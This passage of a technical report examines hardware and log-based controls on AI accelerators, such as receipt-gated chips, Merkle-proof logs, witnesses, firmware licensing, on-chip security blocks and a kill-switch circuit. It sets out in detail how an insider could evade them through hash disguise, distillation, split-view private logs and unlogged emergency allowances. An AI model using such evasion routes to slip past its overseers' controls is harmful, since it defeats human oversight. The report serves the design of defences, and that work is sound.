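Sampling shows that the chip did what the operator declared, but it can't show that the chip did nothing else. The engineer could declare a genuine simulation, run it correctly and run her own work in between. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats checking declared work and finding undeclared work as separate problems. For the second, it suggests estimating a cluster's total computing from measurements such as power use and checking that the declared jobs account for it. A few minutes of extra work on one server would probably fall within the margin of error. An interlock would do better, because it could compare the declared graph with every instruction that reached the accelerator.

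An accurate graph would reveal much more than a power trace. In inference, the chip repeatedly reads the same huge block of numbers without changing it, and each output becomes part of the next input. In training, the chip rewrites the block. Petrie and Aarne think software could learn to detect training, reinforcement learning and even the length of a model's reasoning from such graphs. They estimate that developing the language and the checking system would take 20 person-years, and that exploring these advanced checks would take at least ten more.

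#### What Rice's theorem rules out

No method can let the guarantee processor read any program in advance and always decide correctly whether it runs a frontier model. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as computing the answers of a frontier model. No procedure can examine every possible program and always answer correctly whether it has such a property.

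The theorem leaves a designer with several options. A checker can approve only the programs it can analyse and refuse the rest, including some harmless ones. The designer can also ban programs whose steps depend on the data, leaving fixed lists of operations that are much easier to analyse. Or the guarantee processor can record what a program does while it runs, which requires no prediction. Petrie and Aarne favour such running records and are unsure how much the theorem matters for accelerators in practice.

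Fixed lists would exclude some important models. Mistral Large 4 chooses which of its sub-networks to use for each token, so nobody can list its exact steps beforehand. Running records can handle this, and on a small scale they take little storage. At about 1 KB per kernel, one accelerator produces 10 KB per second, and the engineer's server would produce about 7 GB a day. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would produce 1 GB every second, so the guarantee processors would have to summarise the records continuously.

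Even a perfect record needs interpretation, because the engineer could change a model's hash without changing its answers. She could reorder the weights, or rescale them in ways that cancel out, and the hash would no longer match that of any known model. To reject her job, the checker would have to recognize the structure of a large language model, whatever its exact weights.

#### Following the origin of a model

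Any check based on size will miss distilled models, but a record of their origin might identify them. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to count all the computing that could have influenced a piece of data. Each interlock keeps a list of the accelerators whose work has reached it, with the number of operations each had done, and attaches this list to everything it sends. The receiving interlock merges the list with its own and keeps the higher number for each accelerator. The list is needed because a single running total would count some work twice. If one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 and sends it back, adding the totals gives 5,000 instead of 3,000. The full list for a million accelerators is only about 30 MB.

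A receipt-gated chip could decide whether to require a receipt based on the number of operations in a model's history, a measure designed to enforce limits on training. The rule might require a receipt for any model whose history includes more than 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A small model distilled from a frontier model would inherit the larger model's count, so it would need a receipt too.

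The difficulty is that the count includes everything that could have contributed, however slightly. A spelling corrector that learned from a hundred sentences written by a frontier model would be assigned that model's full count. A model from outside the system would have no recorded history, so the interlock would have to treat it as unexplained data.

#### A restricted programming framework

Companies could also forbid direct access to the accelerator and require developers to use an approved set of functions. The function that generates text could require a receipt, and developers might have to declare a model's size before loading it. This avoids much of the guesswork about which computations need a receipt, because developers could generate text only by calling that function.

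If the framework offers matrix multiplication for physicists, the engineer could use it to assemble a language model. A framework strict enough to prevent this would probably be too strict for researchers, who regularly invent operations that its designers didn't foresee. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting an existing framework such as PyTorch, but caution that its developers didn't write it with security in mind. The accelerator would also have to reject any program that didn't come through the framework, so the restriction would still depend on a check in the hardware.

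### Approval before chips exchange data

A frontier model usually needs several accelerators, which have to communicate. The flexHEG designs include a procedure for setting up that communication, and one version of it resembles a receipt check:

1. The operator declares which accelerators will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor works out from this declaration where its own accelerator will send data.
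3. It obtains the public keys of those destinations. In version 3a, it asks an outside authority, which returns the keys and a signed approval, possibly with limits on time or bandwidth. In version 3b, it looks the keys up in a local table and asks nobody.
4. It generates a random session key for encrypting its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key so that only the approved destinations can read it, and sends it to them.
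6. The destinations decrypt the key, and they can check the sender's approval first.
7. They use the key to decrypt the data that follows.

Petrie and Aarne label version 3a "logging/approval". Because the authority can refuse, its certificate is a licence in this report's terms, though it would also leave a record of every cluster that formed. The trigger doesn't depend on recognising the computation, because chips without approval can't read each other's data.

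Whether this catches the engineer depends on where the designer draws the boundary. If each accelerator has its own interlock, her eight chips need approval before they can share the model. If one casing holds all eight, the data never leaves it and no approval is needed. Larger protective casings are faster to design and deploy, but they would let a small deployment like hers run without approval. An interlock in the network card would also miss a deployment within one server, because it handles only the traffic between servers.

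Larger memories will also weaken the trigger. The 610 GB version of Mistral Large 4 needs eight H100s, but only four of NVIDIA's B200s, which have 192 GB each. A distilled model may fit on one chip and need no approval.

Limits on bandwidth between chips wouldn't help much. Training across many chips requires enormous traffic, but a chip running one slice of a finished model passes on only a few thousand numbers per token. At 65 tokens per second, that is roughly 1 MB per second, far below any limit that would still allow ordinary work.

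Like any licence, the approval also leaves individual questions unrecorded, so every request would need its own receipt as well.

### Exempting jobs instead of catching them

All these triggers are easier to build if the chip requires a receipt by default and exempts only jobs that are demonstrably small. A chip that instead tries to detect frontier models will run everything it fails to recognise, so the engineer can avoid the receipt if she disguises her model well enough. If receipts are the default, she has to fit a frontier model into an exemption, which is harder. The exemptions should rest on quantities that the interlock can measure itself.

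The amount of data entering the chip is a good basis for deciding when to require a receipt, because a model's weights are very large and have to be loaded into the chip. Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of unexplained data into a cluster, provided that the interlock keeps count so that they can't add up over time. A receipt-gated chip could similarly allow 20 GB without a receipt, counted from the last time someone wiped its memory by switching it off. The smallest published version of Mistral Large 4 is 233 GB, which would be well over the limit.

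The engineer could spread the weights over a dozen chips, with less than 20 GB on each, but the chips would have to exchange data to run the model. The rule would therefore also need the approval procedure, with an interlock on each accelerator and one shared allowance for each group of chips that can communicate. Once a large model is in memory under a valid receipt, each new request would need a receipt too, because otherwise the engineer could use a copy that a colleague had loaded.

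At 4 bits per parameter, 20 GB holds a model with 40 billion parameters, so a capable distilled model could run without a receipt under a 20 GB limit. A lower limit would catch more of these models but also require receipts for more ordinary work. A designer can avoid some of this trade-off for the company's own models by keeping their weights encrypted until a receipt arrives, but this doesn't restrict copies that are already unencrypted.

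Most driver tests would fit within the exemption, and so would many simulations, which often start from a small set of inputs and generate the rest of their data on the chip. A weather model that starts from hundreds of gigabytes of observations would not qualify, so its owner would have to log the job with a hash of the observations. An auditor who doubted the job's description could then ask for the file and check it against the hash.

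## Issuing the receipt and verifying it

Suppose a colleague has loaded the company's newest model onto a server under a valid receipt, and the engineer now wants to ask it a question, which needs a receipt of its own. A designer could assemble the exchange from existing log systems:

1. The host passes the request to the chip. The chip hashes it and generates a nonce. It returns the nonce along with the last root hash it saw, a 32-byte value that depends on every entry in the log.
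2. The host sends the log an entry with five fields: the hash of the model's weights, the requester's identity, the hash of the request, the time, and the chip's nonce.
3. The log adds the entry at the end and computes its new root hash.
4. The log sends back the receipt, which holds the entry, the new root hash with the log's signature, an inclusion proof and a consistency proof. The inclusion proof links the entry to the new root, and the consistency proof links the chip's old root to the new one.
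5. The chip checks the signature and both proofs. It also compares the weights, request and nonce in the entry with its own values.
6. If everything matches, the chip discards the nonce, stores the new root hash and runs the model. Otherwise it refuses.

An entry takes up 136 bytes, with 32 each for the hashes, the nonce and the identity, and 8 for the time. Logs for AI agents hold similar fields. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), each entry contains an identifier for the intended action, the type of action, a signed receipt and a hash that commits to the earlier entries. A log with a root hash doesn't need that last field, because the root already commits to all earlier entries.

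Anyone who reads the log could guess a short request, hash the guess, and see whether the hash matches. To prevent this, the company can add a random value to each request before hashing and keep that value with the text. Because the model runs on eight chips, the log entry needs either eight nonces or one nonce from a chip that the other seven trust.

### A device that acts only on proof

The proof checks come almost unchanged from transparent decryption, a technique that stops the holder of a decryption key from using it in secret. In *Making Decryption Accountable*, Ryan (2017) explains the idea with a story from his teens. When he went out, he left his parents a sealed envelope containing a note of where he was going. They could open it if he failed to come home, and if he came home, he could see whether they had opened it.

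In the digital version, a small hardware device holds the decryption key and never reveals it. Anyone who wants to decrypt a message has to enter the request in a log, then give the device the request, the log's new root hash and two proofs, one that the request is in the log and one that the log only adds to the version the device last recorded. If both proofs are valid, the device decrypts the message and replaces its stored root hash with the new one. It stores only that root hash and two keys, one for decrypting and one for signing.

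In *Automatic verification of transparency protocols*, Cheval, Moreira and Ryan (2023) describe a version that splits the decryption key among several such devices, which they call trustees. They checked the protocol with ProVerif, a program that looks for attacks by an adversary who can read, block and forge messages but can't break the cryptography. They proved that if an honest person encrypts a secret and someone else later learns it, she will find the request to decrypt it in the log, provided she can read the log and its proofs are valid.

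The proof covers any number of uses, and it holds even if the log's operator and the person requesting decryption are both dishonest. ProVerif tended to run forever when given the log's data structure and the protocol together, so Cheval and colleagues analyzed them separately. They listed seven properties that the log must have, such as that an entry remains present after the log grows. They showed that their log structures have these properties, then assumed the properties to prove the protocol secure. The protocol model leaves out the splitting of keys among trustees.

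The proof assumes that the trustees decrypt only when both proofs are valid. In a receipt-gated chip, the same assumption requires the firmware, circuits and casing to work correctly, and these are much harder to get right than the protocol. The decryption key exists only inside the trustees, but a copy of a model's weights can run on any accelerator with enough memory. A similar guarantee for a chip would therefore cover only the answers that chip produces, unless the weights stay encrypted until a receipt arrives.

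The property also depends on being able to read the log. Ryan says users who can't read the log, or can't get the device to reveal its root hash, should assume the agreement has broken down. An auditor could treat an AI company the same way, so that the company gains nothing by pretending to lose its connection to her.

### A log with four entries

The log in both papers is a Merkle tree, a structure in which each hash combines the two below it. Suppose the log has four entries, A, B, C and D, and the engineer's is C:

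```
              root
            /      \
         hAB        hCD
        /   \      /   \
      hA     hB  hC     hD
```

Here hA is the hash of entry A, hAB is the hash of hA and hB together, and the root is the hash of hAB and hCD together. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies two hashes, hD and hAB. The chip then does the rest:

- It hashes C to get hC.
- It hashes hC with hD to get hCD.
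- It hashes hAB with hCD and compares the result with the signed root.

If the engineer changes one character of C, the result no longer matches the root. To make an entry that isn't in the log pass the check, she would have to find other hashes that combine to give the same root, which nobody can do in practice.

The consistency proof works in a similar way. If the log held only A and B when the chip last saw it, the chip's stored root is hAB. The operator supplies hCD, and the chip checks that hashing hAB with hCD gives the new root. If someone had since altered A or B, no value of hCD would pass this check. If the log held three entries when the chip last saw it, the stored root is the hash of hAB and hC. The operator then supplies hAB, hC and hD, and the chip recomputes both the old root and the new one.

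Doubling the number of entries in the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A log with 2^40 entries, about 1.1 trillion, needs a proof of 40 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 1,280 bytes. At 10,000 entries per second, a log would take three and a half years to reach that size. The consistency proof is about as long, so the chip has to read roughly 2.6 KB and compute somewhat more than 80 hashes. Even a slow processor can do this in well under a millisecond.

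A simple chain of hashes, in which each entry is hashed together with everything before it, would be far worse for this purpose. Cheval and colleagues explain that proving an entry is in such a chain requires every later entry. To check an old entry in a log of a trillion entries, the chip would have to process nearly the whole log.

### Proof of inclusion and promise of inclusion

The signed promise that a web browser accepts contains no Merkle proof, because the log hasn't necessarily added the certificate yet. If a dishonest log breaks the promise, which Treitz calls an omission attack, someone has to detect it by finding the promise and requesting a proof that the log can't supply. Google runs a service that collects promises from Chrome users who opted in and checks whether the logs kept them. In Treitz's formal model, this auditing removes the need to assume that logs are honest.

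It would work less well for AI chips. The auditing service needs to receive the promises, and the engineer's host could block them. Even if the log were honest, a merge delay of 24 hours would give her server time to write 5.6 million tokens, at the slower speed estimated earlier, before anyone could read the entry.

Browsers don't check inclusion themselves, partly because asking a log about a certificate reveals which sites the user visits. AI chips don't have this problem, since the company has already sent its entry to the log, but they do have to wait for the proof. A log that updates its root once per second delays each request by half a second on average. That adds 3% to the response time for an answer of 1,000 tokens, which takes about 15 seconds to write. For an AI agent that makes many requests with answers of 50 tokens, it would add about 65%.

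The receipt can be smaller if the chip trusts the log's signature. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) uses "inclusion proof" to mean the operator's signed statement that an entry is in the log. A phone can check the signature without contacting the log, as long as the operator handles the signing key properly. But a signature alone gives an auditor nothing to compare. With a Merkle proof, the chip stores a root hash, and the auditor can later check whether that root belongs to the log she has been reading.

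### Old receipts and switched requests

Transparent decryption doesn't need a nonce. If someone resubmits an old request, both proofs still verify, because a log counts as an extension of itself. The device decrypts the same message again and reveals nothing new.

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can give a different answer each time. Without a nonce, the engineer could log one harmless-looking request for a document and use the same receipt to run it 10,000 times. If the chip discards each nonce after use, the matching receipt can't be reused. The chip also has to keep a record of outstanding nonces when it loses power, or erase them all, so that restarting the server doesn't make a used one valid again.

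The receipt has to match the exact request as well. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system that holds an AI agent's payments until a log contains the decision to allow them. While designing an experiment, Arslan found that the system could count a person's approval of a payment of 100 towards a payment of 1,000,000, because it linked the approval to an attempt at the task and ignored what the agent proposed in that attempt. He then reported five ways around his first fix. The system had already passed its own audit, which checked each decision separately and found that each one looked valid.

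The chip avoids this mistake by computing the request's hash itself and comparing the result with the log entry. It then has to run the same copy that it hashed. If the host could change the request in the chip's memory after the check, the engineer could run a different question from the one logged.

### Private logs

Suppose the log's operator is willing to help the engineer, or she has stolen the log's signing key. She makes a copy of the public log, adds her entry to it and gives the chip a receipt from the copy. The signature and both proofs are valid, and the nonce is fresh. This is called a split view, because everyone else keeps reading the original log, which doesn't contain her request.

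Web security researchers have proposed gossip as a defence, in which programs that read a log compare the root hashes they have seen. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn (2017), in *Contour*, point out that gossip exposes a split view only after someone has relied on it. It also fails against an adversary who controls all of a device's communication for long enough. Their concern was malicious software updates, which could switch off the gossip program once installed. An accelerator is even more vulnerable because it normally has no network connection of its own. It receives only what the host passes on, so whoever controls the host can show it a private log and block any message that would reveal this.

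Ryan's remedy is to make the device disclose which log it has seen. Anyone can send the device a value nobody could have predicted, such as the date combined with that day's closing value of a stock exchange. The device signs this value together with its stored root hash. If the root doesn't fit the public log, someone has shown the device a different log.

Once a chip has accepted a private log, it can't easily return to the public one. Its stored root now covers the engineer's secret entry, and no consistency proof can link that root to the public log unless the public log adds the same entry in the same place. So an auditor who collects signed roots once a month would find a secret request made weeks earlier. The stored root has to survive a power cut, because if the chip starts from an empty log after each restart, the engineer can use a private log, restart the server and carry on with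 the public one.

The auditor still finds out late, and the engineer could report the chips as broken before the next check. Witnesses can prevent the split view. Each witness is an independent organisation that remembers the last root hash it signed, and signs a new one only after checking that the log has added entries without changing or removing old ones. The chip then requires witnesses' signatures on the root as well as the log's, and can check them all offline. Because the root covers an entry with the chip's fresh nonce, the signatures can't be older than the request.

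Requiring more signatures forces a dishonest log operator to corrupt more witnesses. Suppose there are five witnesses, and both chips and auditors accept any root with three signatures. The operator then needs to corrupt only one witness. It shows the public version of the log to two honest witnesses and the private version to the other two, and the corrupt one signs both. If chips and auditors require four signatures, the operator needs eight across the two versions and has to corrupt three witnesses. But the chips will then stop whenever two witnesses are offline.

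Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn object that choosing the witnesses and making sure they really are separate takes a lot of coordination. They suggest publishing the root of each batch of entries in the Bitcoin blockchain instead. A device needs only a small amount of data to check that a transaction is in the blockchain, and faking one requires enormous computing power. They estimated in 2017 that this would cost the Debian software project less than $17 a day. But Bitcoin adds a block only about every ten minutes, so it would suit a daily receipt much better than a receipt for each question. Coordination may also be easier for AI companies, since a regulator could appoint the witnesses.

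### How much one receipt should cover

A designer can require a receipt for each request, session or day. The table shows how much the engineer's server could write under one receipt, using the earlier estimates of 65 tokens per second for a single conversation and 770 for about 25 at once. The last column shows how many receipts she would need for her 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each.

| One receipt covers | Output at 65 tokens/s | Output at 770 tokens/s | Receipts for 10,000 documents |
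|---|---|---|---|
| One request, with answers limited to 4,000 tokens | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| A 30-minute session | 117,000 | 1.4 million | 86 or 8 |
| A day | 5.6 million | 66 million | 2 or 1 |

The limit on answer length matters because a single request could otherwise ask for all 10,000 documents.

If the chip requires a receipt for each request, the log holds a hash of every question. If it requires only one for each session, the engineer can log a session as code review, review some code, and then ask her secret question. A daily receipt is weaker still, because one that a colleague obtained in the morning would cover her question that afternoon.

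The chip could recover some of this by keeping a running hash of the requests in a session and refusing to start the next session until that hash is in the log. An auditor could then demand the full list of requests. But if the engineer never starts another session on that chip, nothing forces her to log the last session.

If every request gets a receipt, a service that handles a billion requests a day would add 136 GB of entries to its log daily. Arslan's program verified the cryptography of a log of 100 million events in 254.5 seconds on one machine, so checking a billion would take around 42 minutes. Reading the requests behind the entries would take far longer.

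### When the log is unreachable

People who design controls for AI agents disagree about whether an agent should ever have to wait for an outside system. Chandra and colleagues say it should not: "Nothing at inference time may depend on reaching the governance layer." In their licensing scheme, the chip enforces each licence by itself until the licence expires. Arslan also mentions NovaFabric, a system whose recording "must never stall or fail the agent".

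Other designs make the agent wait until its action is logged. In *LogAct* (2026), a shared log receives every action before the agent carries it out, and in tests this added little time compared with running the model. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), a checkpoint writes each approved action to a log before passing it on. If the write fails, the checkpoint treats the action as rejected.

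Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides having different kinds of harm in mind. Chandra and colleagues exclude agents that could do irreversible harm. An agent that allocates resources on a power grid would be in that group, and a few unrecorded hours there would probably do less damage than the agent stopping because a log server has crashed. Arslan's example is a payment, which may be hard to get back. The engineer's secret question is more like the payment, because she may need only one unlogged answer.

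A company could use both rules. Chips could run a released model for customers under an ordinary licence and require receipts for everything else, including the newest internal model. The exemption would depend on the hash of the released weights. The engineer can easily change the internal model's hash, but she can't make it match the released model's.

A chip could also shorten the wait by adapting the method in Arslan's system, which lets the model write its proposal and holds back only the payment. The chip would run the model while the log processes the entry, then keep the answer in protected memory until the receipt arrives. If the designer accepts a longer wait, the chip could add a hash of the finished answer to the entry and release the answer only after the hash is logged. But users would no longer see the answer appear word by word, and anyone who could read the chip's memory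 could get the answer without a receipt.

Under the strictest rule, if the log fails, requests that already have receipts finish and every new one waits. Longer-lasting receipts have an advantage here, because chips with daily receipts would keep working until the receipts expired. A log that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If the chips accept a receipt from either of two logs that fail independently, they stop only when both are down, which is about 32 seconds a year. If they need receipts from both, they stop for about 17 hours a year. Accepting either log is more reliable, but the engineer could choose whichever operator is easier to corrupt, and auditors would have to read both logs.

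The company may want an allowance for emergencies, such as an hour of use without receipts. The engineer could trigger it by unplugging a network cable, and her server would write between 234,000 and 2.8 million tokens in that hour. To stop her from doing this again the next day, the chip could store hashes of the unlogged requests and restore the allowance only after the log has accepted them. She could still use the allowance once on each server and never reconnect that server. An allowance of a few minutes would cover most brief faults and give her far fewer unlogged tokens.

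If the server crashes after the log has accepted an entry but before the chip has run the model, the log contains a use that never happened. That is much better than a use that was never logged, and the engineer only needs a new receipt when the server restarts.

### False entries

A valid receipt shows that an entry exists. *SoK* (Hicks, 2023), a survey of systems that use logs for transparency, concludes that if the cryptography is sound, the remaining threat to logging is a dishonest operator who controls what goes into the log. The chip can rule out some false entries because it has direct access to some of the facts.

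| Field | What the chip can check |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | That it matches the data in memory |
| Hash of the request | That it matches the request it received |
| Nonce | That it is the one it generated |
| Time | Only that the entry was made after the nonce, unless the chip has a secure clock |
| Requester | At most, that someone used a particular person's key |
| Purpose, if the log asks for one | Nothing |

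The requester field may not identify an administrator, who may be able to create accounts or use a colleague's. Many requests also come from a shared program, such as the company's chat page, so the entry may list only the program unless the program passes on the user's identity.

In Arslan's experiment with loan applications, false descriptions got through even though the log and the checks worked as intended. The system refused every loan whose declared amount was over the limit. But in tests with a simulated model that approved everything, it paid loans whose declared amount was lower than the applicant's text supported, four in one run and three in another. Arslan explains that if a model reads a request for 40,000 as 4,000, every check works on the 4,000.

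The hash of the request lets an auditor check a false description against the original text, but only if that text still exists. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (Wu et al., 2026) points out that a reader's records may all be authentic while another is missing, and that the reader can tell only if someone specified in advance which records are due and when. For a receipt-gated chip, the rules could require the company to produce the text behind any entry within, say, a day, and count failure to do so as a violation. Otherwise an engineer could delete her question and leave the auditor with a hash that nobody can interpret.

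The original text may not reveal much either. The engineer could spread her project over hundreds of dull requests, or ask for "sample documents to test the formatting" and choose wording that makes the model include her hidden instruction. Each entry would still correctly record the weights, request, nonce, time and name.

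## Building the check into firmware or circuits

To check that a use was logged, an accelerator has to generate a nonce, compute hashes, verify signatures and refuse to run if the check fails. A designer can put these steps into firmware, which the maker could send to chips it has already sold, or into new circuits, which only future chips would have. The most detailed published designs check licences, and much of what they describe would also work for receipts. But some parts would be used up within minutes, because a chip may need a new receipt for every question, while one licence covers days of work.

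### Licensing through a firmware update

Under offline licensing, a chip stops working unless its owner regularly gives it a fresh licence. The chip needs no network connection, since the owner can carry the licence to it on a drive. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists offline licensing among the technical means of pausing very large training runs.

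Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes the simplest version he could devise. Each licence is a small file, signed by a regulator, that names one chip, a licence number and a number of clock cycles. His example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last nearly six days on a chip running at 2 billion cycles per second. The firmware works as follows:

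1. When the chip starts, or when its allowance runs out, the firmware looks in permanent memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any used before, that the allowance is plausible, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
3. If no licence passes, the chip refuses to compute and asks for one.
4. If a licence passes, the firmware permanently records its number and adds its cycles to the allowance.
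5. The allowance falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and returns to step 1.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they track time in use, which is easy to write a rule about. The owner loses any unused allowance when the chip loses power.

The scheme depends on the chip's existing security hardware. With secure boot, the chip checks the maker's signature before it loads any firmware, so the owner can't load a version altered to remove the licence check. But the maker also signed the earlier versions, which don't contain the check. Rollback protection blocks these by storing a minimum version number that can only go up. The chip also needs permanent memory that the owner can't rewrite, or the owner could erase the record of used licences and reuse one licence forever.

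For new chips, the maker can raise the minimum firmware version in the factory. For chips already sold, the owner has to install the update, and Petrie suggests using attestation to confirm that the minimum went up. A flaw in one release can last, because an owner who wants to exploit it can decline the next update. The security module that CNAS proposed would force the owner to install the update.

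A chip could record used licences in eFuses, tiny on-chip fuses that burn permanently when written. Chips already store the minimum version number this way, but Petrie guesses that only tens or hundreds of bits are spare. If a hundred are spare and each licence burns one, a chip with a five-year life could get a licence every 18 days. For chips with no spare fuses, he suggests that the chip generate a request containing random data (a nonce) each time it starts. The regulator signs the request, and the firmware checks the reply. A log receipt needs almost the same exchange, with the log in place of the regulator.

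#### Whether existing chips could support it

Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that the scheme could reach existing chips within a year. Licence circuits in new chips would take two to four years. He expected the firmware to be simpler than NVIDIA's limiter on cryptocurrency mining, because it doesn't need to recognise particular workloads. A receipt check would lose part of that advantage, since it has to decide which jobs need a receipt. He warned that the work depends on chip details that manufacturers don't publish.

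Outsiders can only partly tell which chips have the necessary features. NVIDIA's product brief for one version of the H100 lists code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation. Petrie infers from this list that the chip has everything the scheme needs, because rollback protection requires secure memory for the version number. He couldn't tell how much of that memory is free.

NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode relies on a small security processor that verifies the firmware of the processor managing the rest of the accelerator. The system is proprietary, so independent researchers had to reconstruct it from patents and from the traffic between the driver and the chip. NVIDIA does not appear to have disclosed publicly whether its chips, including newer ones, have spare secure memory.

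The main weakness, which Petrie acknowledges, is that without changes to the hardware, someone who physically attacks the chip may defeat the scheme. He thinks such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That offers some protection against training a model on smuggled chips, but a secret deployment may need only eight chips.

A firmware check works much better against the engineer with administrator rights. She controls the host, but she can't alter signed firmware or reinstall an older version, and colleagues would probably notice if she carried a server away. Firmware might give a company that mainly wants to stop its own administrators most of the benefit years before new circuits could.

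### Intel's paid licences

Intel has already sold processors that keep some functions locked until the owner supplies a signed licence. It offered this service, called On Demand, on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors. According to Intel, customers could activate a feature permanently with a single payment or pay according to use. The locked features included circuits for data movement, encryption and database work. The rest of the processor ran without a licence.

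*Intel Software Defined Silicon* (Box, 2022), a message to Linux developers, describes how a processor's owner switches on a feature. The owner first writes a key certificate into the processor's permanent memory, then supplies an activation file. The processor checks the file against that key before switching the feature on. The owner can also read out a record of what is active.

Intel's technical documentation (2022) describes several of the protections in the firmware design. Each licence contains the serial number of one processor and its own identifier, and the count of installed licences only rises. The processor limits the number of failed attempts between restarts. For customers who pay by use, it meters how long it has been powered on and how long each feature has been active, by default in seconds. A verifier can use attestation to check both the licence record and the meter.

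The meter is the part most like a log of uses, but it records only durations. If the engineer's server had such a meter, an auditor would learn that the server had been busy for two days, but nothing about the documents it wrote.

Intel seems to have dropped the service. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reported that Intel archived the project's public code in November 2025 and took most of the documents off its website. The feature is also missing from the newer Xeon 6 processors, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*. Both outlets describe the product as unpopular with buyers, who objected to paying again for circuits already inside the processors they had bought.

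Intel On Demand is decent evidence that a large chipmaker can build licence checks into a mass-market processor. It is weak evidence that the checks would resist a determined attacker, because defeating them would only have saved a customer some money. It also suggests that buyers won't welcome an accelerator that withholds functions unless they want the check themselves or a law requires it.

### Thousands of security blocks

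A firmware check is one program, so an attacker who defeats it controls the whole chip. Petrie's 2025 design spreads the check across thousands of licence-checking circuits, called security blocks, among the chip's ordinary logic. An attacker who defeats one block gains almost nothing. Each block controls one simple but necessary function, such as some of the chip's additions, or a switch that sends data left or right depending on the first bit of its address. If the block has no valid licence, its function stops and the chip's results become useless.

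Each block has its own nonce generator, signature checker and allowance. The generator is a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose timing varies slightly and unpredictably. One published version needs only 70 transistors. The factory builds the public key for checking licences into the circuit, so nobody can change it later. The block holds no secret, so reading out its contents doesn't help an attacker forge a licence.

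The allowance follows four rules:

- It starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.
- It rises by a fixed amount when the block receives a valid licence for its current nonce.
- It falls by one with each operation that the block permits.
- At zero, the block stops the logic that it controls.

The circuits that carry nonces out and licences in don't need to be trustworthy, because an altered licence fails the signature check and the allowance runs out if a licence is blocked. Petrie suggests using one of the small control processors already in NVIDIA's chips to carry these messages.

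#### Checking the figures

The signature checker takes up most of a block. Designers of small devices have built one with fewer than 9,000 gates, and at four transistors per gate that comes to 36,000 transistors. Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000. Then:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion in an H100 = 0.5%

This matches the published figure, though it measures transistors and the blocks' share of the die's area may differ somewhat.

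The paper also calculates the chance that a new nonce matches one that the authoriser has already licensed, which would let an attacker reuse the old licence. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A footnote gives the number of past licences as 36 × 10^12, based on 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips, two licences per day and five years, but those factors multiply to 3.65 × 10^12. The published number fits 10,000 blocks per chip, the figure that the paper uses for area. The mistake doesn't matter, because the chance is about 1 in 10^25 even with the larger number. At a million new nonces per second, an attacker would need around 300 billion years to find a match.

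The number of blocks matters more for the amount of data that leaves the chip. Petrie puts this amount at about 10 kB. At 16 bytes per nonce, 1,000 blocks send out 16 kB and 10,000 send out 160 kB. He notes that this output may worry owners of data centres disconnected from the internet. A nonce should look random, so nobody can easily tell whether a tampered chip has hidden stolen data in it.

The blocks also complicate the chip's physical layout, and a faulty one could stop legitimate work. The first chips with these blocks would take years to reach buyers, and replacing older chips would take longer.

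#### Blocks that rely on different assumptions

If all the blocks were identical, a single flaw in their design could let an attacker unlock the whole chip. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several designs, including some with different signature algorithms, and sketches three more variants that each remove something an attacker might defeat.

One variant has no random number generator, because an inspector can't easily confirm that a generator is truly unpredictable. The block instead builds each nonce from its own ID and a count of the licences it has used. It stores the count in antifuses, which are bits that a high voltage sets permanently. Five years of daily licences need 1,825 bits, rounded up to 2,000. The voltage comes from outside the block, so an attacker might be able to cut it off.

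Another variant avoids public-key cryptography, since a future quantum computer might forge the signatures and experts are still reviewing the replacements. The block and the authoriser share a 256-bit key, and the authoriser proves it holds the key by encrypting the block's nonce. But each block then contains a secret that an attacker could try to extract. The authoriser also has to store every key, which takes 320 GB for a million chips with 10,000 such blocks each.

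The last variant uses no cryptography at all. Each block holds 10,000 secret bits, and the authoriser has a copy. The nonce names 50 positions, and a valid licence must contain the bits at those positions. Because every licence gives away some of the secret, Petrie would issue these monthly and allows for about 100 in five years. In the worst case they reveal 5,000 bits, half the total. An attacker who had collected them all would know about 25 of the 50 bits in the next licence and have to guess the rest:

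2^25 combinations ≈ 34 million guesses

With a one-second delay per guess, that takes about a year. It would probably take somewhat longer, because randomly chosen positions overlap and 100 licences would reveal closer to 3,900 bits.

### The Princeton stop signal

For the Princeton undergraduate thesis *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) built a related circuit that disables a chip's computing or slows it down when an outside monitor sends a 64-byte message. The circuit checks the message using ChaCha20-Poly1305, a standard method, with a secret key stored on the chip, and it uses a counter to reject repeated messages. It picks the message out of the data travelling from the chip's cache to its memory, at a point not visible to the operating system or the running model.

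Forzani wrote the design in RTL, a description of a circuit detailed enough to simulate and later turn into a layout. He added it to two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, and confirmed that it accepted genuine messages, rejected replayed ones and switched as intended. Checking a message took about 1,376 clock cycles, roughly a microsecond on a modern accelerator. The circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area. On an H100, a millionth of the area holds about 80,000 transistors, or two of Petrie's blocks. These tests show that the logic works, but not how a manufactured chip would behave, and both test designs are far simpler than a commercial accelerator.

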